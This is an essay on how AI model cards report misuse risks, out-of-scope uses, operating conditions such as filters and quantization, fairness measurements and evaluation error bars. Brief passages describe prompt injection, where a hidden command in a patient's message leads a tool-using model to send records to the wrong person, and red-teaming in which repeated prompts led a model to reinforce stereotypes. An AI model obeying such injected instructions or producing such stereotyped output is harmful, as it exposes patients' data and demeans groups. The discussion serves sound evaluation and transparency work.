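Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have left out example questions and testing methods partly for security reasons. The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, explains that publishing a safety test can create an information hazard, by giving people knowledge that makes harm easier, or an attention hazard, by alerting them to a danger they had not thought of.

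A developer who wanted to say nothing about misuse could use this concern to argue that developers should leave out details of misuse because they help attackers and are of little use to other readers.

Some details clearly help attackers, such as a prompt that reliably defeats a safeguard. The danger lasts if the model's weights are open, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Even a general description of safeguards can aid misuse. Kale and colleagues point out that if model cards help honest users find well-protected models, they also help offenders find unprotected ones.

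Other details are of almost no use to an attacker. For example, a fraudster can learn that a voice generator can imitate voices without reading its model card. Rao and colleagues acknowledged that criminals could also consult their catalogue, but published it because everything in it was already public.

Anthropic publishes real cases of misuse in separate threat reports, not in its model cards. It publishes them to help governments, security teams and other AI developers recognise similar threats. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes several cases from the September 2026 report, including a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali.

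The claim that other readers gain little is harder to defend. They do gain little from a warning such as "makes mistakes", but that is a reason to write a better warning. The bank with the voice login would gain a great deal from knowing how often copied voices fool people.

In November 2026 OpenAI published a model card, with evaluation details, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Makers of such tools have usually kept this information private. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) argue that people working in child safety now have, for the first time, the information they need to use such a system as effectively as possible. The colleagues include Margaret Mitchell, lead author of the 2019 model card proposal. A platform needs to know how many images a classifier misses to decide how much human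 checking to add, though offenders might also learn something from the error rates.

A developer can leave out dangerous details and still name the category of misuse, describe the test and report the result. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, did this for an unreleased OpenAI model. It explained that the test covers virology methods that could be used for good or harm, gave the score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, and reported that the model had outperformed every human expert who took the test. None of this would help anyone make a weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* also compares a new model with its predecessor on each category of forbidden content and notes which differences are statistically significant.

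The Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends publishing a test's general method, main findings and limitations, along with one example question with the hazardous parts removed. It recommends sharing full attack scenarios only with trusted experts and keeping specific weaknesses private until the developer has fixed them or a set period has passed. Reed and colleagues compared reports from three companies, each of which belongs to the Forum or is part of a member company. The reports came out in the months after the brief, but none included an example question.

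McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers show an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, the details that must stay secret, and include that body's statement in the report. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests redacting sensitive passages or restricting who can read the riskiest reports. Readers also need to know that something has been left out. *Evaluation Cards* asks developers to explain how they weigh openness against the risk of misuse, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions.

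If a model crosses a danger threshold, the Forum's brief allows developers to withhold most of the potentially harmful information and publish little more than the overall level of risk. The public would then know least about the most dangerous models, which makes an independent body's statement especially important in those cases.

For most models on Hugging Face, none of this is necessary. A developer who leaves a risk template blank is probably not protecting a secret, and the developer of the voice model could warn about telephone scams without explaining how to run one.

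## Out-of-scope use and operating conditions: where a model should not be used and what it needs to work safely

Developers use the heading "out-of-scope use" for at least four different statements: that they prohibit a use, that the model is unsuitable for it, that they don't support it, and that they haven't tested it. A clinic that wanted the model to draft advice on doses would respond differently to each.

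| Statement | What it means for advice on doses | What the clinic can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | The licence, the usage policy or the law forbids it, however well the model does it | Get permission or choose another model |
| Unsuitable | The developer has reason to think the model does it badly | Send those messages to a person |
| Unsupported | It may work, but the developer will not fix faults in it | Go ahead only if it can handle problems itself |
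| Untested | The developer has not checked | Run a trial first |

More than one of these can apply to the same use, since a licence may forbid something that nobody has tested. But none of them implies another, because a model can be very good at a prohibited task and an unsupported use may work for years.

Meta's card for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, puts prohibited and unsupported uses in the same out-of-scope entry. The entry covers use that breaks the law, use that Meta's policy or licence prohibits, and use in languages or capabilities that the card does not list as supported. It therefore includes both fraud and a clinic's use of the model to write to a patient in Haitian Creole. ConductAtlas, a website that compares platforms' terms, quotes another passage of the card, in which Meta allows developers to fine-tune Llama 4 for languages beyond the 12 supported ones if they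 follow the licence and the policy and take responsibility for safety. Someone who read only the out-of-scope entry would not know that this is allowed for Haitian Creole.

### Three hard cases

Medical advice from a general chat model is difficult to classify as in or out of scope, partly because the term covers so much. In its card for Gemma 4, an open-weight family released in 2026, Google DeepMind reports scores on MedXpertQA, a benchmark of difficult medical questions. On the part with images, the largest version got 61.3% and E4B, one of the small versions meant for phones and laptops, got 28.7%. The card has no list of out-of-scope uses and does not mention medical use anywhere else. Google has tested some medical knowledge, but replying to a worried patient is a different task, and the card reports no test of it. A clinic also has to check which version a score belongs to, since the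 61.3% does not apply if it downloads E4B.

In a card that Tang and colleagues reproduce in anonymised form, another developer noted that the model "will offer medical diagnosis when prompted to do so". This doesn't establish whether the diagnoses are correct, but the clinic could still act on it by blocking requests for a diagnosis. "Not for medical advice" would be harder to act on, because it is unclear whether "take it with food" counts as advice. It would be more useful for the developer to name specific tasks. The model might be unsuitable for advising on doses, untested for explaining a leaflet and good at moving an appointment.

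The second case is a language absent from the tests. Near the top of the Gemma 4 card, Google DeepMind claims "multilingual support in over 140 languages". Further down, it claims "out-of-the-box support" for more than 35 languages, which it does not name, and says it trained the models on more than 140. The models may not work well in the other 100 or so without further training. Training on a language doesn't mean supporting or testing it, so a developer who has only trained on it should write "untested" rather than "unsuitable", since the developer doesn't know that the model is unsuitable. If there is a reason to expect trouble, such as very little training text in Haitian Creole, the developer can add it.

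In the third case, someone runs a model without the content filter that its developers used when they evaluated it, though the use itself may be ordinary. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev*, the card for a large image generator, the licence requires deployers to use filters or manual review, and the company may check known deployers at random. The company also makes a smaller family called FLUX.2 [klein], whose 4B version reached Hugging Face on 15 January 2026, according to NVIDIA's *flux 2 klein 4b*. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* describes filters or manual review as compulsory for the larger 9B models but only encouraged for the 4B models, so running a 4B model without either does not breach its licence. These rules don't show how much more harmful material the models would produce without the safeguards.

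### Operating conditions

A safety test measures a model under one set of operating conditions, the things that must hold for a reader to expect the reported behaviour. If one of them changes, the model may still behave as reported, but the test is no longer good evidence that it will.

Filters are the easiest operating condition to quantify. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of dangerous requests, and a filter catches 90% of those answers. The developer reports a rate of 0.5%, but anyone who runs the same model without the filter gets 5%.

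Google DeepMind says it ran all its safety tests of Gemma 4 without filters. Adding a filter should not increase harmful content, although it may block some harmless messages. Black Forest Labs reports that outside testers tried to make the final version of FLUX.2 [dev] produce sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images. The testing used about 2,800 prompts and included a comparison with other open-weight models. The company describes the result as "high resilience" but does not give a failure rate. In a post of 24 February, Black Forest Labs (2026) wrote that standard moderation by deployers can remove "most, if not all" of the remaining weaknesses in these areas. The model would still have those weaknesses when run without moderation.

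The system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model before any user writes to it, can matter in the same way. If the model refused to discuss doses because the developer's test prompt included that instruction, a clinic that writes its own prompt may lose the refusal. Settings matter too. Google DeepMind recommends the same sampling settings for every use of Gemma 4, including a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely word). The models also have a thinking mode, in which they reason step by step before answering. In the card's benchmark table, only the older Gemma 3 is labelled "no think", which suggests that Gemma 4 got its scores with thinking on. But the card's first code example turns thinking off, so a reader who copies it may get worse answers than the scores imply.

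Tools and permissions change how much damage a mistake can do. If a model only writes drafts, a nurse can delete a bad one, but a model that can also open patient records and send messages could follow a hidden instruction to send one patient's records to another. A test in which the model could only write text would not measure this harm.

Hardware matters mainly because it can force a deployer to compress the model. The largest Gemma 4 model has 30.7 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 61 gigabytes, too much for an ordinary office computer. Quantization rounds them to 4 bits each, which reduces the total to about 15 gigabytes. Four bits can distinguish only 16 levels, so many slightly different weights end up the same. Most answers may hardly change, but whether a model refuses a request can depend on a narrow margin between two possible next words, and rounding can change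 which one the model picks. Deployers can find out whether this has happened only by testing the compressed version.

Documentation does not always distinguish a compressed model from the full-precision version. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein 4b nvfp4*, the card for a compressed model, repeats the limitations and out-of-scope wording of the full-precision card. The FLUX.2 [dev] card includes code for running a 4-bit version on a gaming GPU, but its test results are for the "release checkpoint". The card does not state whether the 4-bit version resisted the test prompts equally well.

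Language is also an operating condition for the safeguards around a model. A filter built mainly on English may miss content in Haitian Creole that it would catch in English, so the clinic could have the filter switched on and still get little protection.

A model card can easily call for human review, but that review is hard to reproduce. In the clinic with 15 bad drafts a week, a nurse who catches 90% of them lets one or two through, while a hurried nurse who catches half lets through seven or eight. Both nurses meet the instruction "Use with human oversight". A useful entry would specify who reviewed the outputs in the developer's test, what they checked and roughly how long they had.

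Conditions can also get lost when people copy a model. Black Forest Labs requires users to accept its terms before they can download FLUX.2 [dev] from its Hugging Face page. Unsloth, which publishes versions of other developers' models, has put up a copy with the same legal terms, but users can download it without accepting them first.

### What readers can do with real entries

Stable Diffusion v1-4, an image generator from 2022, has one of the better-known entries. The *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*, from the German university research group CompVis, states: "The intended use of this model is with the Safety Checker in Diffusers." Diffusers is Hugging Face's software for running image generators. The checker compares each finished image with a fixed list of "not safe for work" concepts, which CompVis keeps secret to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

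A deployer can act on this by leaving the checker on, but cannot learn from the card what the checker looks for or how many images it misses, and so cannot tell whether a children's drawing app would need a second filter. Readers could also miss the condition altogether. The card for an earlier version, CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, has the same text on misuse and out-of-scope use but no passage on the checker. The file history of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* includes an edit called "Add safety module functionality to readme", so someone probably added the passage after the card first appeared.

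CompVis separates misuse from out-of-scope use, which the Hugging Face template fails to do. Misuse includes impersonating people without their consent and spreading disinformation. Under out-of-scope use, CompVis explains that the developers did not train the model to represent people or events truthfully. A newspaper could therefore decide not to illustrate real events with it. CompVis took both entries from the card for DALL-E Mini, another image generator, and noted that they apply "in the same way". That seems right for the out-of-scope entry, because neither model was a source of facts. CompVis separately lists more specific limitations: the model cannot produce legible text, works less well in languages other than English, and struggles with requests such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere.

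A model's licence can also permit a use for which the model is unsuitable. According to the project's README, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the licence allows commercial use, but the developers do not recommend putting the model into products without "additional safety mechanisms and considerations". They do not specify which mechanisms would be enough.

The README also says the licence has use restrictions "informed by the model card". By contrast, the card for Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 [klein] base 4B lists seven things under "Out-of-Scope Use" for which the model "may not be used", but states that nothing in the card restricts the licence. The licence is Apache 2.0, so the list adds no legal restriction, although the law already forbids several of the items. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* include a list of prohibited uses in the agreement, but the Gemma 4 card gives Apache 2.0 as the licence.

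Six of the seven items on the FLUX.2 [klein] list concern illegal or harmful conduct. Only the last, on fully automated decisions that affect a person's legal rights, would help a well-meaning user avoid an unsuitable use. The most useful statement about what the model is unsuitable for is under "Limitations", where Black Forest Labs writes that it is "not intended or able to provide factual information". Mamirov and colleagues found that about 60% of cards covered out-of-scope use, but they may have counted lists like this one, which are mostly about misuse.

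An anonymised card for a language model, which Tang and colleagues present as one of the more comprehensive they found, is more helpful to a well-meaning user. Its developers put assessing individuals, "such as for employment, education, or credit", out of scope, so an employer can see that the model shouldn't be used to rank job applicants. But the developers also rule out generating factual content and writing summaries that need to be reliable. Most people need reliable summaries, so a reader who followed the card strictly would hardly use the model at all, and others will probably ignore the warning. The developers explain that the model isn't reliable enough for these uses, but they don't give an error rate that would help a reader decide which summaries are safe enough.

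The most usable limits in the Gemma 4 card are technical. The models that accept audio can take at most 30 seconds of it, so a clinic that wants to transcribe a two-minute voicemail has to split the recording. Video can last at most 60 seconds at one frame per second. The limitations section is much vaguer and includes, for example, a warning that open-ended or highly complex tasks "might be challenging".

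Some cards refer readers to another card instead of listing limitations. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) published a card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that helps robots reason about their surroundings. For its known limitations, the card refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026). That card refers them to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), which in turn refers them to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), first published eight months before the robotics card. Unless Google has updated the Gemini 3 Pro card since, a robotics engineer who opens all four is unlikely to find any limitation specific to the robotics model.

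### Does a general-purpose model have a scope?

Some developers think that nobody can write a proper out-of-scope entry for a general-purpose model, because it can do more tasks than anyone can list, and without a full list nobody can say where the suitable uses end. Tang and colleagues interviewed a developer who had previously worked on a model that detected empathy in text. He found that model's use easy to define, but said of large language models, "You can't specifically say it should be used for this purpose."

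He is right that a complete list is impossible. The 2019 proposal suggests ruling out tasks that people could confuse with the intended one. That works for a smile detector, but when a model has no single intended task, there are no obvious candidates to rule out.

A developer can draw a boundary without listing everything outside it. Developers know what they tested, because every test set is finite and somebody chose it, so they can describe that range and mark the rest as untested. For example, in a passage quoted by ConductAtlas, Meta states that it tested Llama 4's image understanding with up to five input images, and that developers who go beyond this are responsible for their own deployments. Someone who wants to submit eight images then knows that they need to run a test, even if Meta never anticipated their use.

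An incomplete list of unsuitable uses is still useful. An employer would find a warning in the entry on employment, education and credit even if the developers had forgotten many other unsuitable uses.

One limit of stating the tested range is that the number of combinations multiplies with each added condition. A developer who tests 12 languages, 20 tasks, two levels of compression, and the filter both on and off has 960 combinations to cover. Most developers will test each condition separately and hope that the results combine, so the card should state which combinations they ran.

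It is also hard to decide whether a use falls within the tested range. If the developers tested a model on medical exam questions in Spanish, a clinic might wrongly assume that the tests also covered Spanish messages from patients, who misspell drug names, leave out symptoms and ask three things at once. The developers can reduce the confusion by describing the test material or including an example, but someone still has to judge whether the new use is similar enough.

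The option also rewards developers for not testing. A developer who tests advice on doses and gets bad results has to write "unsuitable", while one who never runs the test can write "untested", which looks better. If nearly every use is marked "untested", the word becomes boilerplate. The label also leaves the testing to the reader. One developer told Tang and colleagues that his documentation asks users to "re-check" the model in their final use case. That is sound advice for a company with engineers, but nobody at the clinic can easily follow it. Writing "untested" is therefore a poor substitute for testing the common or dangerous uses that developers can foresee.

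I think the "no scope" argument therefore defeats the demand for a complete list, but not the demand for a boundary.

### An entry for the clinic

A typical card might read, "Not intended for medical advice or other high-risk uses. Performance may vary in other languages." The invented entry below is longer, but the clinic could check its plans against it line by line. It would see, for example, that the tested range includes Spanish but not a 4-bit version small enough for its office computer.

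> We tested this model on drafting replies, in English and Spanish, to patients' messages about appointments, bills and repeat prescriptions. We used the 16-bit weights, the system prompt supplied with the model and our content filter, and the model had no access to records or other tools. A nurse spent about a minute checking each draft. The model is unsuitable for advice on doses because it made errors that the nurse did not always notice. The licence prohibits using it to send patients a diagnosis without regulatory approval. We do not support versions that other people have compressed or fine-tuned, and we do not fix faults in them. We have not tested the model in other languages, on photographs or messages about children, with 4-bit weights, or without the filter or the nurse's check. Users would need to run their own trial before relying on it in any of these cases.

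## Fairness and robustness limits: the difference between a warning and a measurement

A model can treat groups of people unfairly in two main ways. Representational bias is a tendency to portray a group in a stereotyped or demeaning way, as when nearly all the nurses in a model's stories are women. Unequal performance means that the model works worse for some groups than for others, as when it misreads Spanish messages more often than English ones. Either can occur without the other. A speech recogniser may transcribe Scottish accents poorly without ever producing a stereotype, and a model that often produces stereotypes may still translate equally well for all groups.

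Robustness is how well a model's behaviour holds up when its inputs change. The change may be an accident, such as a misspelt drug name, a difference in context, such as a long conversation before the question, or an attack, such as a command hidden in a patient's message. Attacks need a different kind of figure from accidents because an attacker can keep trying. If a hidden command works 3% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A success rate therefore means little unless the developer also states how many attempts the testers made.

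Fairness and robustness overlap when groups phrase the same question differently. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) generated versions of the same questions in the styles of different demographic groups and found that the answers diverged by up to 0.28 on its measure. Countermeasures such as removing the demographic cues and taking a majority vote over several answers lowered the maximum divergence to about 0.22. However, the styles were imitations and may not match how members of those groups write.

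A developer can document fairness or robustness limits with a warning, which is usually boilerplate such as "may produce biased content", or with a measurement, which gives the test, the groups or changes it covered, and the result.

### What an average can hide

Suppose the clinic wants a model to transcribe its voicemails, and the developers report serious errors in 4% of 1,000 test recordings. The invented figures below break that result down by the callers' age and sex.

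| Callers | Recordings | Serious errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 65 | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| Women under 65 | 400 | 10 | 2.5% |
| Men 65 and over | 150 | 4 | 2.7% |
| Women 65 and over | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All callers | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

If the developers had reported results by sex alone, the clinic would have seen failure rates of 3.6% for men and 4.4% for women, neither of which would have caused concern. Results by age alone would have shown 3.3% for younger callers and 7% for older ones. The model fails on one in five recordings of older women, but this is visible only when the results are broken down by both sex and age. It doesn't stand out in the average because older women made only 5% of the recordings.

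*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, in general, success for age and for gender separately does not imply success for the two combined. It recommends publishing the worst-off group's result next to the average, and including margins of error for small groups. Fifty recordings is a small sample, but even the low end of the plausible range for older women, about 11%, is far above the rate for any other group.

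### What developers publish at release

The most detailed count of such results is in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which examined the documents that developers published with 186 model releases. It also examined 248 later sources, most of them studies and leaderboards by outsiders. It scored seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

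A subject scored 0 if there was no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention such as "Our model can exhibit X", 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test and put its result in context, so a warning could score at most 1. The scores measure how fully a test was reported, not the quality of the test.

Developers reported no evaluation of bias for 125 of the 186 releases (67%) and none of unequal performance for 121 (65%). These releases scored 0, although some may have included a generic remark, which could also score 0. The average score was about 0.7 out of 3 on each subject, mostly because so many releases scored 0. The 61 releases that scored above 0 for bias averaged about 2.1, so developers who addressed the subject tended to publish some kind of result. Scores on the two subjects sometimes differed. Alibaba, for example, averaged 0 for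 bias but 1.4 for unequal performance.

Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting on bias has declined, and they interviewed developers about the reasons. Their quarterly figures average about 0.9 from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, and less than 0.4 over the following year. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its latest release in the study. The decline may not have lasted. The average rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, the last in the study, although that quarter had only 11 releases. Reporting on unequal performance showed no similar decline between the two earlier periods, averaging about 0.7 in both.

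Some cards for flagship models have since covered these subjects at length. A 2026 system card from Anthropic has sections on political even-handedness, on prompt injection (commands hidden in material the model reads) and on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes.

In the study by Reuel and colleagues, outside evaluators scored an average of 2.64 across all subjects, compared with 0.77 for developers. The developers' average seems to include reports they published later, since the release documents alone average about 0.56.

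The comparison favours outside studies because developers scored 0 for every subject a release left out, while outside studies were scored only on the subjects they tested. Without the zeros, the developers' averages for bias and unequal performance rise to about 2, which is much closer to 2.64 but still below it.

Outsiders also cannot fully make up for what developers leave out. They mostly test well-known models, and they may publish results after people have started using a model. Developers can be late too, as when OpenAI published a fairness evaluation of GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model.

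### Forty-three requirements and ten cards

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej listed 43 things that a model's documentation should explain, drawing on sources that included 26 guidelines on ethics and AI. They then looked for these in ten Hugging Face cards, five that earlier studies had praised and five for models trending in early 2025. Together, the five praised cards covered 13 of the 43, and the five for trending models covered 11.

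Of the ten cards, only Salesforce's card for CTRL, a text generator, explained any measures for making the model more robust or limiting harm, although 17 of the 26 guidelines call for this. The card described how the developers had tested for harmful output. None of the cards explained how the developers protected the model against outside attacks or looked for bias in the training data, during training or in the output. Yet almost all the praised cards discussed biases and performance limits. Their developers knew about the problems and warned readers, but did not explain how they had checked for them.

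Ten cards are too few for a reliable percentage. If a tenth of all cards explained how their developers looked for bias, a random sample of ten would include no such card about a third of the time. All ten cards linked to other documents, which may contain some of the missing explanations.

### Two cards side by side

Tang and colleagues reproduce two anonymised cards that show what a reader gains from a measurement. One is the language model card whose developers put assessing people for employment, education or credit out of scope. Its risk section is much less helpful. The developers write that the model "may" generate hateful or sexual content, overrepresent some viewpoints, contain stereotypes and personal information, make errors and repeat itself. They do not say which groups the stereotypes concern, estimate how often any of this happens or describe any test.

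The other card is for a model that takes both images and text. Its developers showed the model pictures of people and asked it to describe each person's appearance and then write a CV, a dating profile or something about the person's recent arrest. They analysed the wording of the answers statistically. They also published accuracy scores for gender, race and age, with standard deviations, next to the scores of another model. (Tang and colleagues blanked out the numbers to keep the card anonymous.)

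The developers also did red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. The model generally avoided responding to offensive prompts. After several attempts or a guided conversation, however, it tended to jump to conclusions when careful analysis was needed and frequently reinforced stereotypes.

A recruitment agency that read this could remove photographs from applications before the model saw them. A company running a public chatbot would learn that one refusal proves little, and could test longer conversations or limit their length. A fine-tuner could repeat the same three requests on the modified model and check whether the answers had got worse. The list of things the model "may" do is too general to guide any of these steps.

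Even the better card leaves questions open. It uses "frequently" in place of a number. The excerpt doesn't explain whether the standard deviations describe the spread between groups or between repeated runs. If they describe the spread between groups, a large one would itself be a sign of unequal performance. The column headings suggest that the accuracy scores show how well the model recognises a person's gender, race or age. If so, a high score does not prove that the model treats people equally across these groups.

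### Why two tests of one model can disagree

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, argue that even published fairness measurements for generative models are rarely comparable. Evaluators often leave out the prompts, the sampling settings, the scoring method or how they handled refusals, and any of these can change the result.

To demonstrate this, they tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. They asked it for texts about Christian and Muslim men and women who worked as chief executives, nurses, engineers or teachers. Each text was a job applicant's profile, a story, a summary of an incident at work, or a personnel memo. With five wordings of each request, two sampling settings and five repeats, this came to 3,200 texts. A program flagged every text that contained any of 12 words, such as "submissive", "fanatical" or "quiet".

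Suppose an auditor objects whenever the rate for any group is above 5%. In the stories, all four groups were over the limit, with Muslim men highest at 23%. In the personnel memos, the highest rate was 4%, so the auditor would object after testing only stories but not after testing only memos. The rate also varied with the sampling settings. In stories about Muslim men, it was 17% at a low temperature and 29% at a higher one. In the memos, the rate for Muslim men was 7% at the low temperature, so an auditor who used only that setting would have objected to the memos too.

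The word list probably explains part of the gap. A story about anyone might mention a quiet street, while a personnel memo seldom would, so the higher rate in stories is not all stereotyping. Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that each kind of request brings its own vocabulary. Their description of the four groups as nearly identical across all the texts is less convincing, because the pooled rate for Muslim men (10.4%) was about twice the rate for Muslim women (5.3%). They also tested a small, fairly old model, and today's large models may give steadier results. Readers can raise these objections only because the team published its prompts, word list and results in full.

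The choice of scorer can matter as much as the choice of prompts. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 check the work of its automated graders on 250 prompts. The results differed most for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic investigated by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one of them sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

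The measured disparity also depends on the formula, even when the answers are the same. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models questions that the accompanying text did not settle, so the right answer was "unknown". On one measure, the differences between groups were close to zero for every model. On another, the disparity was infinite for all but one model on questions that combined race with social class. An infinite disparity can come from a very small difference. If a model gives a favourable answer about one group once in 1,000 questions and never about another group, the difference is a tenth of a percentage point, but the ratio is infinite.

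Refusals can hide unfairness. If a model refuses 30 of 100 requests about one religion and 5 of 100 about another, an evaluator who scores only the answers may find no difference. Refusals were too rare in the Qwen test to matter, but Vladimirova and colleagues cite work by Khorramrouz and Levy in which refusal rates differed by gender, nationality, religion and sexual orientation.

Their remedy is the Fairness Card, a supplement that records how someone tested a model for fairness. It has eight mandatory fields:

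- the exact model or product, and how the two differ
- its intended and out-of-scope uses
- the harms the test covers, and whose view of harm it adopts
- the groups, including combinations of at least two traits
- the procedure, including prompts, sampling settings and the treatment of refusals
- the scoring method and any pass mark
- what the developer did to reduce bias, and what that cost in usefulness
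- the plan for monitoring the model after release

An academic who tests one model could fill in a shorter version. A company would also have to cover the filters and other layers around its model. If it could not release its test data, it would explain why and still describe the procedure.

A completed card would make results easier to compare, but it would not make the model fair or the test good. Vladimirova and colleagues concede that a developer could choose prompts that make the model look good. They recommend reporting the worst result for any group and keeping the same prompts across versions, which would make this harder.

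### Does disagreement about fairness justify silence?

A developer might object that nobody agrees on what to measure. Racial categories that make sense in the United States may make little sense in Brazil, and a test that sorts everyone into men and women leaves some people out. People also disagree about what is harmful. One reader may think a story that mentions a Muslim engineer's faith is respectful, while another thinks it reduces her to her religion. Some formal definitions of fairness conflict with each other. A published score could make one contested choice look objective, and a company could then cite it as proof that its model is fair.

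This is a good argument against a single fairness score or a universal pass mark, but a weak one for publishing nothing. It applies much more to stereotypes than to unequal performance, because people mostly agree on whether a transcript matches a voicemail. They may still disagree about how to group the callers, but the developer can state which groups the test used.

Publishing only an average also involves a judgement about whose errors count. In the voicemail example, older women get 5% of the weight in the 4% figure because they made 5% of the recordings. Readers cannot see this weighting unless the developer reports who was in the test.

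*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) accepts that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for a model with so many uses, but argues that it is still possible to specify the processes that providers and deployers should follow. Readers could also group some of the results themselves. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) presents a leaderboard on which users set their own priorities and see how the models compare. A developer who published the result for each test item, where privacy allowed, would let readers do the same for groups the developer had not considered.

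The objection is strongest for a developer who cannot sensibly define the groups or has no means of testing them. Someone who fine-tunes a storytelling model as a hobby may reasonably run no bias tests. But that person can still write "I did not test for bias" under any theory of fairness. Reuel and colleagues had a rule for scoring such statements but found none.

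## Quantified uncertainty: how sure a reported result is

Suppose a developer tests a model on 60 questions about medicines, and it answers 48 correctly. The model card reports a score of 80%, which leaves a clinic unsure about four things.

| Uncertainty | Why the clinic should care | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Another 60 questions might have been harder or easier | More questions |
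| Variation between runs | The model might get 46 or 50 right if it took the same test again | Repeated runs |
| Validity | Exam questions may be unlike patients' messages | A more realistic test |
| The model's own confidence | The model may sound as sure of its 12 wrong answers as of its 48 right ones | A check on how often it is right when it sounds sure |

Developers who quantify uncertainty usually put an error bar on a chart or a "±" after the score. Either can cover sampling error, variation between runs, or both. Neither shows whether the test measures what it is meant to measure, or how sure the model sounds in its answers.

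### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. The developer wants to know what the model would score on the whole pool. If the model gets a proportion p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For 80% on 60 questions, the standard error is 5.2 points, so the interval extends about 10 points either way, from 70% to 90%. With 1,000 questions, it would extend only 2.5 points either way. Because n is under a square root, a developer needs four times as many questions to halve the margin.

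The formula works badly on small tests. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that relying on the theorem is fine for tests with thousands of questions but not for tests with fewer than a few hundred. For the clinic's 4 errors in 200 messages, the formula gives a range of 0.1% to 3.9%. The range of 0.8% to 5% given earlier came from Wilson's method, which works better for small samples and rare errors. If the clinic used the simpler formula, it would plan for at most 12 bad drafts a week instead of 15.

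If a model never fails in testing, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. The developer needs to calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate, p, instead. The chance of 300 independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1% and smaller when p is higher. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. This means that 300 trials without a failure do not rule out 10,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

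All of this requires independent questions, and many tests ask several questions about the same passage or translate one question into several languages. If the questions come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between results within a group, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

When r is 0, grouping makes no difference, and when r is 1, each group gives as much information as a single question. With 1,000 questions in groups of 10 and an r of 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large, so the margin grows from 2.5 points to 4.8. The 1,000 questions then give about as much information as 270 independent ones.

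The effect can be large. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, consists of 250 problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on versions of the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. Meta's report on Llama 3 is a rare case of a developer publishing confidence intervals, but Miller concluded that its intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow.

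### What an error bar covers

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same test. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also attributes variation to hardware, the test environment and the evaluation procedure.

A developer can reduce this variation by having the model answer each question several times and averaging the results. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

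Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as an easier way to get a steady score. At zero the model always picks its most likely answer, which changes the behaviour being tested. Suppose a model takes a true/false test, and its chance of being right varies evenly across the questions from one third to certainty. It would score 67% on average at its normal temperature and 75% at zero, so the score at zero would not be useful to people who run the model at its normal temperature.

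Repeated runs can also produce a misleadingly small error bar. Suppose the developer runs the 60-question test five times, and the model gets 47, 48, 48, 48 and 49 right. The developer could publish "80% ± 1", which fairly describes the spread between runs. But all five runs used the same 60 questions, so the margin of error from the choice of questions is still nearly 10 points.

SecureBio published a score of 52.0% ± 0.3% for an unreleased OpenAI model. The 0.3 more likely describes variation between runs than a standard error for the choice of questions, because a standard error that small would have required about 28,000 independent questions.

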